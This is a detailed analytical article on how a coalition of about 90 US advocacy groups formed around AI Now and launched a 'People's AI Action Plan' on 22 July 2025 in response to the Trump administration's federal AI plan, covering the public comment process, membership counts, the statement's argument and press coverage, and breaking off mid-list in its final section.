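# The People's AI Action Plan coalition: how it formed, what the AI Now Institute did, and its July 2025 launch

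## The federal plan and its public comment process

The People's AI Action Plan coalition was a group of about 90 US labor, civil rights, consumer, environmental and technology policy organizations. On 22 July 2025, it published a joint statement on AI policy as an alternative to "America's AI Action Plan" (the federal plan), which the Trump administration released the next day.

### The order and the request for comments

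On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main order on AI. His administration argued that the order had held back innovation by placing burdensome requirements on private developers. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's dominance in AI and required an action plan within 180 days. That deadline fell on 22 July. The coalition's press release gave it as 23 July, the day the plan came out.

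The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the drafting of the plan and began by asking the public for ideas. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), issued on OSTP's behalf, appeared in the Federal Register on 6 February and was open for comment until 15 March. Anyone could submit one response of up to 15 pages, and respondents had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution.

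The notice suggested some twenty topics, from chips and data centers to export controls. It did not name civil rights or consumer protection, although "risks, regulation and governance" came close and respondents could address any relevant subject. The notice also set the plan's goal, which was to sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" off private companies. Respondents were to propose actions toward that goal. A group that wanted more requirements could say so, but it would be challenging the goal rather than proposing ways to meet it.

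Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump’s forthcoming AI Action Plan* (2025) put the number of comments at nearly 9,000 and named Paul McCartney, New York governor Kathy Hochul and OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who had written or co-signed one. Some later members of the coalition also filed comments. For weeks, outsiders could read only the comments that respondents published themselves. *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that on 18 March the Federal Register's website counted more than 8,700 comments but displayed none.

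OSTP released the full set of comments on 24 April. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, handled the request, and its official page holds 10,068 responses after the removal of duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. The total is probably higher than the March count because people could also send comments by email and post. The comment period lasted 37 days from notice to deadline, a little over five weeks. The White House announcement described it as seven weeks, which is roughly the time from the executive order to the deadline.

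### What a request for information requires

A request for information (RFI) obliges an agency to do very little. In this one, the government promised only to take comments "into consideration". Lynne Parker, then OSTP's principal deputy director, was warmer in the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), where she looked forward to "incorporating the public's comments and innovative ideas", but commenters could not enforce either statement.

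Agencies have stricter duties when they write regulations. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) traces these duties to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires an agency to publish notice of a proposed rule and let the public comment before the final rule takes effect. This process is called notice-and-comment rulemaking. Courts also require the agency to respond to significant comments, and they can strike down a rule if the agency doesn't.

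None of this applied to the federal plan. OSTP put out no draft for comment and did not have to explain which suggestions it adopted or rejected. The plan was also not a rule. Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who wrote most of it, called it a "should" document with no "shalls" in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave a few weeks after leaving the government. IAPP's *AI in every home* contrasts the plan with the accompanying executive orders, which do bind federal agencies. So an organization whose comment OSTP ignored had no rule to challenge in court, but it could object in public, which is more or less what the coalition went on to do.

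A formal rulemaking would not have given ordinary commenters much more power. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people submit to agencies about AI, drops mass-comment campaigns from its data because earlier research found that they have little measurable influence on final rules. In *Whose voice counts?* (2026), Arsenault and Kreps describe notice-and-comment as long dominated by well-resourced actors with specialized knowledge.

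Aaronson and Moreno examined an earlier request for comment on AI, issued in 2024 by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, and concluded that officials had not been responsive to the comments. The request concerned AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. It drew 326 comments, 74% of them from individuals. The request for the AI Action Plan drew about thirty times as many comments.

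### Who commented

Most of the 10,068 submissions came from private citizens writing about copyright. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a technology policy think tank, used AI tools to extract recommendations from every submission and put them in a searchable database. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 9,313 individuals, about 93% of the total. Around 95% of their submissions concerned AI and copyright, and many discussed the effect on artists. About 40% were anonymous or carried an obvious pseudonym.

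IFP also judged over 90% of the individual submissions to be extremely short, negative and without substance. It looked for policy ideas mainly in 721 submissions from organizations, and its database holds 4,784 recommendations. IAPP's count of about 755 submissions from organizations of all kinds equals the total minus the 9,313 from individuals. Whether a comment has substance depends on what the reader wants from it. An illustrator who sends two angry sentences asking the government to stop companies from training models on her work has stated a policy preference, even if officials could not use her wording in a list of actions.

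A Harvard Kennedy School working paper, *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), sorted the same comments another way. The researchers read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to classify the full set. They first compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models' labels matched about 99% of the time for the type of respondent and about 85% of the time for the comment's outlook, which had six possible labels, including "Accelerationist", "Safety Advocate" and "Public Interest AI". The researchers chose Gemini because it cost much less, and tightened the prompt with counterexamples. They discarded 485 comments that the model flagged as unserious, off topic or too vague, and corrected a few errors by hand. That left 16 comments from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from "civil society".

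These figures are easy to misquote. The 16 comes from the prompt, which listed sixteen companies by name and reserved the Big Tech label for them. Small Tech covers all other technology companies and the venture capital firms. "Civil society" covers everybody else: individuals, nonprofits, universities, think tanks, media outlets, governments, trade associations from every industry (including the US Chamber of Commerce), and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo.

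The 9,318 is close to IFP's count of 9,313 individuals only by coincidence, since Carvão and colleagues excluded hundreds of comments and included several hundred organizations. The figure doesn't count advocacy groups or measure support for what they wanted. The 99% agreement is only limited reassurance, because it shows that two models applied the same definitions alike, and the problem is with the definitions.

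### Where industry and advocates parted

Commenters disagreed most sharply over federal preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. Just Security, a law and policy journal, compared the major submissions and lists Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, as explicit supporters. Google asked the administration to back preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, the most capable AI models. The Business Roundtable wanted federal legislation "with strong preemption" that would also protect consumers, and cited the trouble its members already had with differing state privacy laws.

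Investors made the same demand for somewhat different reasons. Carvão and colleagues read the submissions as showing that large companies wanted scale and certainty, while venture capital firms worried about startups that cannot afford a compliance department. True Ventures warned of a "50-state AI regulatory morass". Andreessen Horowitz argued on more constitutional grounds that the market for AI models is national and involves interstate commerce, so the federal government should take the lead in regulating it.

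On the other side, according to the working paper, civil society organizations welcomed local experimentation and lawmaking closer to citizens. This claim is based on the submissions its researchers read by hand, eleven of which came from universities, advocacy associations and think tanks, and the evidence they quote for it is thin. For example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, observed that state legislatures had begun to grapple with questions of fairness, which does not amount to a defense of state power. The dispute became much clearer that summer, when the Senate voted on a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

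Advocacy groups were more specific about harm. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights cited denied loans, wrongful arrests, worse health care and barriers to housing, and asked for legally enforceable bias audits and impact assessments. Respondents also disagreed about government use of AI. OpenAI called federal adoption "unacceptably low" and proposed waiving or streamlining some compliance rules for pilot programs. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that rushing adoption would waste public money on "snake oil", and it wanted independent oversight of AI in national security and intelligence work.

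IFP's count of topics shows the same pattern across many more submissions. Advocacy organizations tended to write about ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property. The frontier developers wrote about infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

The commenters did not divide neatly into camps, though. Anthropic, a frontier developer, favored mandatory testing of models for national security risks if evidence of such risks appeared. IBM and Microsoft accepted governance frameworks as long as they stayed voluntary. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Meta both opposed restrictions on open models. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, complained about Big Tech's dominance much as a consumer group might.

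### Drafting the plan

Ball has given the fullest account of how OSTP turned this into a plan. He was describing his own work to a friend, so the account is better evidence of procedure than of who influenced whom. He told Statecraft that OSTP "held the pen" and that he held it personally for most of the process. He thought this mattered a good deal, because when two agencies want incompatible wording, the person who controls the document decides between them, even if his office has no budget or formal power over either.

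By late April he had a draft about 75% similar to the final text. Outsiders first saw the full set of comments at about the same time, three months before the coalition's launch. OSTP could read them earlier, and about six weeks passed between the closing date for comments and that draft.

Getting agencies to agree took most of the next two and a half months. The White House normally circulates a whole document to every department with a stake in it, but Ball feared leaks, delay and stray objections from career staff, so he divided the plan. Each agency received the recommendations that concerned it, along with their introductory paragraph and the neighboring recommendations under the same objective. He estimated that this created 20 to 40 parallel reviews. He also used AI to simulate agencies' likely objections before he met them. Offices within the White House saw the full text about a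 month ahead. The agencies saw it only at the very end, and even then they had to approve only their own parts. Ball describes no stage at which the public could respond to a draft, and he does not say whether any company or outside group saw one informally.

Ball said that many of the comments were very helpful and some were extremely useful. His main example was a set of specific, practical submissions on power for data centers, which brought him up to speed on the subject. Groups representing dairy farmers gave him perspectives he would never have considered, but the plan ended up without an agriculture section because he did not have enough proposals he felt sure of. He also said he had done most of the research behind the plan before he joined the White House.

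Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also titled *Whose Voice Counts?*, analysed the text of the published letters. After cleaning up the text, they counted word frequencies and applied topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They then compared what individuals, academics, companies and others wrote about with the topics of the federal plan. Individuals voiced strong concerns about how AI would affect life, while other respondents were more concerned with its development. The plan mainly matched the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and gave less room to individuals' concerns.

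The overlap in topics doesn't show whether companies persuaded OSTP or asked for what it already planned to do. For the general direction, it seems more likely that they asked for what OSTP already planned, since Executive Order 14179 had made removing barriers the goal two weeks before the request for comments came out. On specific points, such as power for data centers, Ball says he learned from the comments.

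## How the coalition was assembled and what AI Now did

The AI Now Institute, a research and policy organization in New York, was one of the groups that convened the coalition. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University in 2017, and by 2025 Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West were its co-executive directors. Its staff publish research, testify before legislators and work with unions and community groups.

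AI Now set out its view of AI policy in *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), published on 3 June 2025, seven weeks before the coalition's launch. *Artificial Power* argues that the push to put AI products everywhere gives AI companies and their owners power that goes well beyond their wealth, and that AI is "being used on us" as well as by us. On this view, AI policy is mostly a contest over who decides where the technology goes, and safer products alone wouldn't settle it. AI Now wrote it for community organizers as well as policymakers, which helps explain why the coalition included teachers' unions and opponents of data centers alongside technology specialists.

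### Earlier joint work

Three groups that later joined the coalition had already written AI policy together. In August 2023 AI Now, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published the framework "Zero Trust AI Governance". They wanted the government to enforce existing laws immediately and adopt simple, clear prohibitions. They also wanted companies to have to prove their systems were not harmful, instead of the public having to prove harm.

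In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy, after nine private "insight forums" with executives, researchers and advocates. Kak and Myers West called the forums "a stalling tactic" and said the process was closed and dominated by industry. AI Now and other advocacy groups responded with a "shadow report" as an alternative to the roadmap. The coalition took a similar approach in July 2025, but published its alternative before the official document came out. Its press release mentions neither the shadow report nor the 2023 framework, so its connection to them is an inference from shared participants and a similar method.

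Many more of the later members joined the fight over the moratorium. On 14 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a budget provision that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing their laws on AI systems, AI models and automated decision systems. Five days later the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress sent House leaders a letter opposing it. More than 140 others signed the letter, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025).

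Demand Progress' letter *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) called the provision "total immunity". The signers argued that a company could deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm and still not answer to lawmakers or the public. They also noted that two-thirds of states had considered AI legislation, and that Congress had passed no comprehensive protections to replace it. "Total immunity" was an exaggeration, since the signers assumed that general laws, such as those on negligence and discrimination, would survive. They argued more narrowly that regulators would struggle to enforce those laws without the transparency that state AI rules could require.

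Under the Senate's version, states would have to accept the moratorium to receive certain federal broadband funds. On 25 June, Demand Progress sent senators a revised letter under the same title that described this condition as "budgetary blackmail". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights organized a separate letter with more than 50 signatures. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

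Coalition members later treated the vote as proof of public anger. The groups probably did help defeat the moratorium, but the margin is a poor measure of how many senators they persuaded. In a podcast interview, *Considering Trump’s AI Plan and the Future It Portends* (Hendrix, 2025), Myers West pointed out that even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main proponent, ended up voting against it. So at least one of the 99 votes against the moratorium came from a senator who had wanted it and had given up on it.

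The campaign and the coalition overlapped. Of the 88 coalition members AI Now listed, 38 had signed the House letter, four of them through affiliates (Free Press, for example, signed as Free Press Action). The same 38 had signed the Senate letter. AI Now signed neither letter. Its documented part in the fight was Kak's testimony against the ten-year ban, according to the institute. Demand Progress says it led the campaign, and its education fund later joined the coalition.

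AI Now also had its own network. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan and colleagues thank people from 18 other organizations that later appeared on the membership list for contributions and feedback. Eight of those organizations had not signed the House letter, including the Athena Coalition, MediaJustice and the Open Markets Institute. Together, the House letter and the acknowledgments include 46 of the 88 names on the membership list. This is good evidence that many members already knew one another or knew AI Now, but it doesn't show how anyone recruited them. No organizer has said publicly that they worked from either list.

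Members had also used the official comment process. The Center for Democracy & Technology and New America, a think tank, both answered the request for information. New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025) announced that its Open Technology Institute had signed the coalition's statement, and presented this as a follow-up to those comments. Members have themselves stated few such links between the comment process and the coalition. The Leadership Conference also filed a detailed comment, but it is not on the coalition's membership list.

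### Who organized the coalition

Myers West gave the most direct account of AI Now's role. She told Hendrix on 23 July that AI Now and "a whole group of other organizations" had looked at the signs of what the administration was planning and "co-convened a group around an alternative plan". She was describing her own organization's work, but her account is more believable because she shared the credit. She didn't name the other conveners. Maia Woluchem of Data & Society and Ryan Gerety of the Athena Coalition, whose groups had both signed, joined her in the interview. Myers West mentioned their groups as sources of policy ideas but didn't say they were conveners.

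News reports describe AI Now's role in similar terms. In the Associated Press story *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*, O'Brien and Swenson (2025) wrote that AI Now "helped lead the effort" and quoted Kak from a call with reporters. AI Now excerpts two other news stories on its website. One reports that AI Now helped organize the statement, and the other names it only as a signatory, alongside EPIC and the Writers Guild of America East. The reporters may well have taken their descriptions from AI Now, so these stories add less support to Myers West's account than independent reporting would.

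AI Now's role in the launch is consistent with this account. The AI Now Institute published the press release with the membership list, and the first people quoted in it are Kak and Myers West. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, published the same release without the list as *People’s AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight*. It evidently shared the publicity work, but that doesn't make it a convener.

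Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan*, an entry in an online directory of technology projects, goes further than the other sources and lists AI Now as the plan's "parent organization". The directory marks the entry as "claimed", which suggests that someone connected with the project took charge of it, but a directory field is weak evidence of ownership. The entry also classes the plan as a nonprofit founded in 2025, whereas the coalition presented it as a joint statement with a website.

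AI Now was one of the lead organizers and the most visible of them, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the sole founder or the owner. No public account identifies the statement's drafter, the date recruitment began, the source of any funding, or a steering committee or other governing body. The press release refers to the Senate vote of 1 July, so the organizers must have finished the release in the three weeks before the launch, though they could have started recruiting much earlier.

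### Counting the members

The coalition announced "90+" members on 22 July, but other totals soon appeared:

- Color Of Change (2025), a racial justice group and a member, gave the figure as over 80 on 23 July.
- Jones (2025), in *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump’s AI agenda*, reported more than 80 on the same day.
- The Associated Press story by O'Brien and Swenson put the number at 95.
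- Myers West told Hendrix that it was "now over 100".
- The directory entry gives "130+". Civic Tech Field Guide added the entry on 24 July 2025 and last changed it on 23 March 2026, so the figure could date from any time in between.

These totals are more consistent than they seem. "Over 80" is a correct if cautious description of 88 names, and Myers West's "now" implies that groups were still signing. AI Now's published list was also incomplete. It omits New America's Open Technology Institute, which announced on 22 July that it had signed, and National Nurses United, a union whose president, Cathy Kennedy, gave a statement for the press release. Common Dreams (2025), a progressive news site, named the union on launch day among the coalition members whose work appeared on the website. These two groups would bring the list to 90, so "about 90" is a fair figure for the launch. The directory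 is the only source for the later growth to 130.

The number of organizations is also a poor measure of how many people they represent. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), with about two million members, counts once, and so does Blood in the Machine, a newsletter by one journalist, Brian Merchant. Some related organizations are counted separately, such as the Economic Security Project and its offshoot, Economic Security California.

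The table sorts the 88 names by each group's main work and shows how many in each category had signed the House letter in May, directly or through an affiliate. Some groups fit more than one category. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, for instance, is in the labor row but could as easily be in the environmental one.

| Main work | Members | Signed the House letter | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
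| Technology policy, digital rights and media | 30 | 14 | Algorithmic Justice League, Fight for the Future, Mothers Against Media Addiction |
| Economic justice, consumer protection, antitrust and investor advocacy | 16 | 9 | Consumer Federation of America, American Economic Liberties Project, Oxfam America |
| Labor and workers' rights | 14 | 8 | SEIU, Tech Workers Coalition, National Employment Law Project |
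| Environment and energy | 10 | 2 | Clean Air Council, Friends of the Earth, Memphis Community Against Pollution |
| Civil rights, disability rights and legal aid | 10 | 4 | Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, New Disabled South, National Organization for Women |
| University centers and research networks | 5 | 0 | Emory Digital Humanities Lab, Temple University Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology |
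| Other | 3 | 1 | Local Progress, Blood in the Machine |

Technology groups were the largest category but made up only about a third of the list. Four members were unions: SEIU, the American Federation of Teachers, the Writers Guild of America East and the American Association of University Professors, which is also a professional association. The other ten in the labor row were mostly advocacy groups, legal organizations and networks of technology workers.

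A higher proportion of the environmental groups than of any other kind were new to the moratorium campaign. Eight of the ten had not signed the House letter, and several were local, such as Just Transition Northwest Indiana and Georgia Conservation Voters. They probably joined because of data centers. By July the press was reporting that the federal plan would ease environmental requirements for data centers and power plants, which may have seemed more relevant to a group that works on air pollution than a ban on state AI laws.

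Some large organizations that had signed the House letter are missing from the list, including Mozilla, Common Sense Media and the Brennan Center for Justice. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which work partly on the risks of advanced AI, are also missing. These organizations may have declined, signed later or never received an invitation.

### What signing committed a group to

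Signing committed a group to little beyond a general aim. Jones described the text as a six-sentence statement that put the needs of Americans over those of Big Tech lobbyists and offered no specific policy guidance. The coalition didn't really dispute this. According to the AI Now Institute's release, the "concrete pathways" would be found in member organizations' work and would differ by issue and sector.

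Members attached their existing proposals to the common statement. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, used *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan* to offer a roadmap it had already written with Mozilla. The roadmap would block mergers and exclusive partnerships between dominant AI firms, separate parts of their businesses, and require them to give others fair access to computing power. Color Of Change wanted Congress to require bias audits and community consent for technology infrastructure. EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) describes the joint call as building on EPIC's years of work on transparency and fairness. The release did not require Open Markets to support bias audits or EPIC to support breaking up companies.

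This made it easier to bring together groups that disagreed. Stop Gen AI could sign alongside the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had opposed restrictions on open AI models in its comment to the government. But it also left the coalition without an agreed list of demands to put to Congress. By contrast, everyone who signed the moratorium letters asked for one provision to be removed from the budget bill, though they expected to disagree about other parts of it.

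Members continued to make such demands in separate letters. On 23 July, the day after the launch, Demand Progress sent President Trump a third letter under the same title, this time opposing the reported inclusion of preemption in the federal plan. The same 38 coalition members signed it, and AI Now again did not.

Members were also free to judge the federal plan for themselves. In Public Knowledge's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, Nicholas Garcia, a lawyer at the group, called the plan a handout to entrenched technology companies. He also thought the White House had heard some of what experts said in the public comments, citing the plan's support for better ways of evaluating AI.

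## The launch of 22 July and what the statement said

On the morning of Tuesday 22 July, the coalition published its joint statement on its website. The AI Now Institute and Public Citizen posted the press release, which quoted their staff as well as Cathy Kennedy of National Nurses United and KeShaun Pearson of Memphis Community Against Pollution, a group that objects to Elon Musk's xAI data center in the city. MLex, a regulatory news service, carried the release at 10:35 a.m. Washington time under the headline *Consumer protection, tech groups launch their own AI action plan* (2025). Open Markets and EPIC promoted the website on Bluesky at 11:06 and 11:46, according to posts that Common Dreams reproduced. Kak also spoke to reporters on a call that day.

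### Publishing before the federal plan

The groups had not read the administration's plan when they responded to it. The Open Markets Institute wrote in its announcement that the administration would unveil the plan "tomorrow". Myers West told Tech Policy Press that the organizers had gone by "the tea leaves".

The coalition could draw on press reports about the White House plan. Politico had reported that the plan would cut environmental requirements for data centers. Nextgov/FCW, which covers government technology, had obtained documents about three coming executive orders on infrastructure, exports and "woke" AI. Common Dreams cited both reports on launch day, and both turned out to be right.

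The groups did not yet know the plan's details. On the call, Kak told reporters that the coalition expected it to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth", according to O'Brien and Swenson. In the release, she and Myers West went further and stated as fact that Big Tech interests had written it.

The organizers did not explain the date in the release, but they called the launch a "direct counter-weight" to the administration's agenda. Publishing before the federal plan probably helped, because reporters preparing stories on that plan would already have a response to quote.

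O'Brien and Swenson's preview for the Associated Press appeared at 6:54 a.m. on 23 July, before the federal plan came out, and its last three paragraphs were about the coalition. The AP then rewrote the story around the published plan but kept those paragraphs. Fortune (2025) and WCCB Charlotte's *Trump’s new AI plan leans heavily on Silicon Valley industry ideas* both carried the updated version, which raised the number of groups from 95 to "more than 100" but left Kak's words unchanged. Readers of that version therefore learned what the coalition had expected of the plan, but not what it thought of the published text.

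### The argument

The mission statement in the release is five sentences long, or about 140 words. (Jones counted six sentences, perhaps because the website's version differed slightly.) The argument runs as follows:

1. American AI must benefit the American people first.
2. Lobbyists for "Big Tech and Big Oil" must not write the rules at the expense of freedom, equality, workers, families, air and water.
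3. People need good jobs, working public institutions, safe online spaces for children, and clean, affordable energy. The economy needs innovation, fair competition and relief from technology monopolies.
4. The country therefore needs a People's AI Action Plan that delivers public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that lobbyists were writing the rules, but the mission statement gives no evidence for it. The organizers try to supply some in a longer background section of the release, where they argue that AI companies had stepped up their lobbying, pushed for the moratorium and sent a "wishlist" to the people who wrote the federal plan. They describe those people as technology leaders with ties to venture capital and the defense industry.

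The claim about lobbying is well supported. The nonprofit Issue One found that eight of the largest technology companies had spent a combined $36 million on lobbying in 2025, according to a Guardian report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted. Meta alone had spent $13.8 million and hired 86 lobbyists. These sums cover all of the companies' lobbying, so they show general influence but not how much anyone spent lobbying on the federal plan.

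The claim that the plan was "written by Big Tech interests" is weaker. It is fair as a complaint about influence, but it isn't literally true. Dean Ball of OSTP wrote most of the plan, and anyone could submit recommendations. According to *Trump’s AI plan*, by CNN's Eadicicco and Duffy, White House officials said they had drawn on recommendations from academia, civil society and the private sector. But the administration was close to technology investors. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, was one, and the podcast he co-hosted also co-hosted the event where Trump presented the plan.

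The mission statement doesn't explain what oil companies have to do with AI. The connection is presumably electricity, since Trump had tied AI's demand for power to his push for more gas, coal and nuclear energy.

In the background section, the organizers also accuse companies of pushing unsafe AI into schools, workplaces, hospitals and children's screens. They say that AI is "overwhelmingly" deployed in coercive and high-stakes settings such as immigration and policing, where people's rights are routinely violated. They give no figures, and the claim is hard to believe when so many people use AI for writing, searching and programming. It would have been easier to defend the claim that the harm is worst in those settings.

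The four aims at the end are so general that almost nobody would reject them, and they resemble the administration's own. Public Knowledge's *Hopes and Fears for President Trump’s AI Action Plan*, published before the federal plan came out, quotes the administration's stated goals as "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Public Knowledge signed the coalition's statement but also described what it hoped the federal plan might contain. The two sides disagreed mainly about how to reach such goals and who should decide.

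The organizers' answer to the second question is the most radical part of the release. They want teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the communities that AI affects most to drive decisions about where and how institutions use it, including the decision that some AI technologies are "never used at all". They claim a right to refuse AI technologies, but they don't name any that should be off limits or say whether people would exercise that right through legislation, union contracts or local votes. The passage is in the background section, not the mission statement, so it is unclear whether every member agreed to it.

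### The catalogue of members' proposals

The coalition put its policy content in a catalogue on the website, which presented members' existing reports and campaigns as "actionable ideas". On launch day Common Dreams named twelve organizations whose work appeared there, including Accountable Tech, Friends of the Earth and New Disabled South. The entries vary considerably in kind. *Trump Administration's Reckless AI Agenda*, a petition from Public Citizen, calls on Congress to ensure that AI delivers for the American people before Big Tech's profits. Three others, on competition, patient care and data centers, are much more detailed.

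*Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024) is a roadmap on competition that Open Markets and Mozilla published nine months before the launch. Von Thun and Hanley worry that a few companies will control AI because they own the computing power, sign exclusive deals with AI developers and favor their own products. The Open Markets Institute wants regulators to cancel existing exclusive deals as well as stop new ones. It proposes barring a company that dominates one layer of the industry, such as cloud computing, from owning businesses in another. It also wants customers to be able to move their data and switch between cloud and AI services.

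The roadmap addresses governments around the world, and Open Markets adapted it slightly for an American audience. Open Markets' launch-day summary dropped the first recommendation, to strengthen "ex-ante" competition regimes. These set rules for dominant companies in advance, so that regulators don't have to prove a violation first. The United States has no such federal regime for digital markets, which may be why Open Markets left it out.

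The entry on patient care is a two-page bill of rights that National Nurses United issued in April 2024. It lists seven rights, beginning with care in person from a licensed professional. Several would require new law or new union contracts:

- A regulator would have to test and approve any new technology before hospitals used it, and developers and hospitals would have to show that it was safe.
- Patients would have to opt in before anyone used AI to diagnose or treat them.
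- Nurses could override an AI system's decision when that was clinically appropriate, without risking discipline.
- Unions could bargain over whether a hospital adopts a technology at all, before management selects it.

The last of these is one concrete form of the right of refusal in the coalition's release. The union also wants clinicians to be given an understandable rationale for what large language models output. Read strictly, this could keep such models out of clinical care, because developers can't yet fully explain why a model produces a particular answer.

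National Nurses United's *Risky Business* justifies the demand for testing by claiming that almost no AI is currently tested or validated. That claim is too sweeping, since the Food and Drug Administration reviews AI products that count as medical devices. It is more plausible for the software that hospitals use to set staffing levels, which is one of the nurses' main concerns.

*The Costs of Data Centers to Our Communities* (Finn, Sugerman and colleagues, 2025) is a guide for local organizers in the fight over data centers. Its contributors came from Kairos, MediaJustice and Free Press, all members of the coalition. They want to stop the rapid growth of data centers, end the tax breaks that states and cities give them, and open the negotiations to the public.

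Their best evidence concerns money and secrecy. Ohio gave up about $123 million in sales tax to data centers in 2024, and at least ten states give up more than $100 million a year. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued a newspaper to keep Google's water use secret. Records later showed that Google's data centers had used 355 million gallons in 2022, or 29% of the city's water.

The evidence on jobs is more mixed. The guide reports that some data centers have as few as 18 permanent workers, which is a fair point against a large subsidy. It also claims that data centers create 100 times fewer jobs than other development, but that figure is per unit of energy, and any energy-intensive industry would do badly on that measure.

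The case against tax breaks also has a difficulty. Finn and colleagues quote a Microsoft executive who couldn't recall a site chosen because of tax incentives. If his experience is typical, states could end the incentives and keep the revenue, but that alone would do little to stop companies from building.

### Values or a plan?

The organizers had anticipated Jones's complaint about the lack of policy guidance, since they had left the specifics to members' own work. EPIC likewise promised in its launch-day post that all the member groups had "concrete, actionable ideas".

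This is good evidence that the members had proposals, and it allowed more breadth than would have been easy in a single document. The three entries above are aimed at different people: competition regulators, hospitals and health regulators, and residents who can put pressure on a city council. Much of what Finn and colleagues want is up to state and local governments, so it would fit awkwardly in a list of federal actions.

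But these proposals don't yet form a plan, because nobody has decided which matter most or what to do when they conflict. Open Markets wants more companies to have the computing power to build AI, while Finn and colleagues want to halt data center construction. The nurses' approval process could be harder for a small developer to afford than for Google, which would work against Open Markets' goal of a more open market. The federal plan, which the coalition criticizes, did recommend more than 90 specific actions.

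The mission statement ends by saying that the country needs a People's AI Action Plan, which suggests that the plan was still to come. O'Brien and Swenson read it this way and described the groups as "calling for" one. The release, however, announced that the coalition had launched the plan.

The ambiguity caused confusion in some of the coverage. Mahomet Daily, a local news site, reported in *Trump Administration Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan Sparking Concerns Over Deregulation* that the coalition's plan required bias audits, environmental assessments for data centers and a right for individuals to sue over algorithmic discrimination. None of these is in the joint statement. Some resemble proposals from individual members, such as Color Of Change's call for bias audits, so the site may have treated the catalogue as a common platform.

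### Press coverage and the argument about China

The statement reached a wide audience, but mostly as a short passage in stories about the federal plan. Eadicicco and Duffy gave it two sentences in the middle of their CNN report. Tech Brew's *4 takeaways from Trump’s sweeping new ‘AI Action Plan’* (2025) mentioned it after praise from the technology industry. The Guardian and Ars Technica also reported it. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quoted it at some length among other reactions. BBC's *Trump AI plan aims to cut red tape and 'partisan bias'* quoted Myers West criticizing the federal plan but did not mention the coalition.

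Only smaller or more sympathetic outlets covered the launch as a separate story. Common Dreams and ConsumerAffairs' *2025 Internet News* (2025) both led with it on 22 July, and the ConsumerAffairs item relied heavily on the press release.

Jones's piece for Semafor focused on Third Way in its headline and most of its reporting. Third Way, a center-left think tank, published its own AI agenda on 23 July, and it was more specific than the coalition's statement. It called for Democrats to offer federal land for data centers, recruit foreign AI talent and use robots in public services. This detail was only part of the reason for the attention, since Third Way had also given Semafor the agenda first.

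The administration's main argument for moving quickly was competition with China. Sacks told reporters on 23 July that America had to remain the dominant power because AI would have profound effects on the economy and national security. Neither the coalition's statement nor its press release mentions China. But on the call with reporters, Kak predicted that officials would answer every question about jobs, air, water or children with "But what about China?" She urged Americans to reject the claim that the industry was overregulated and to keep "baseline protections for the public".

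Kak was objecting to the use of China to change the subject, and she had a point. Even if the United States must stay ahead, it doesn't follow that a hospital should use untested software or that a city should keep a data center's water use secret. The administration also wasn't pursuing that lead as single-mindedly as its argument implied, since Nvidia and AMD had announced a week earlier that they had its approval to sell some advanced chips to China. But Kak's reported remarks don't address the harder question of how much delay the coalition would accept if a protection slowed American developers.

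## What the launch changed and what followed

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on 23 July, the day after the coalition's launch. It has three "pillars" and 30 objectives. Each objective has a short list of recommended actions for federal agencies, more than 90 in all. Ball told Statecraft that he had looked for actions agencies could take with their existing legal powers and budgets.

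- **Innovation** (15 objectives) covers removing regulations, supporting open models, training workers, speeding up the use of AI in government and the military, and research into how AI models work.
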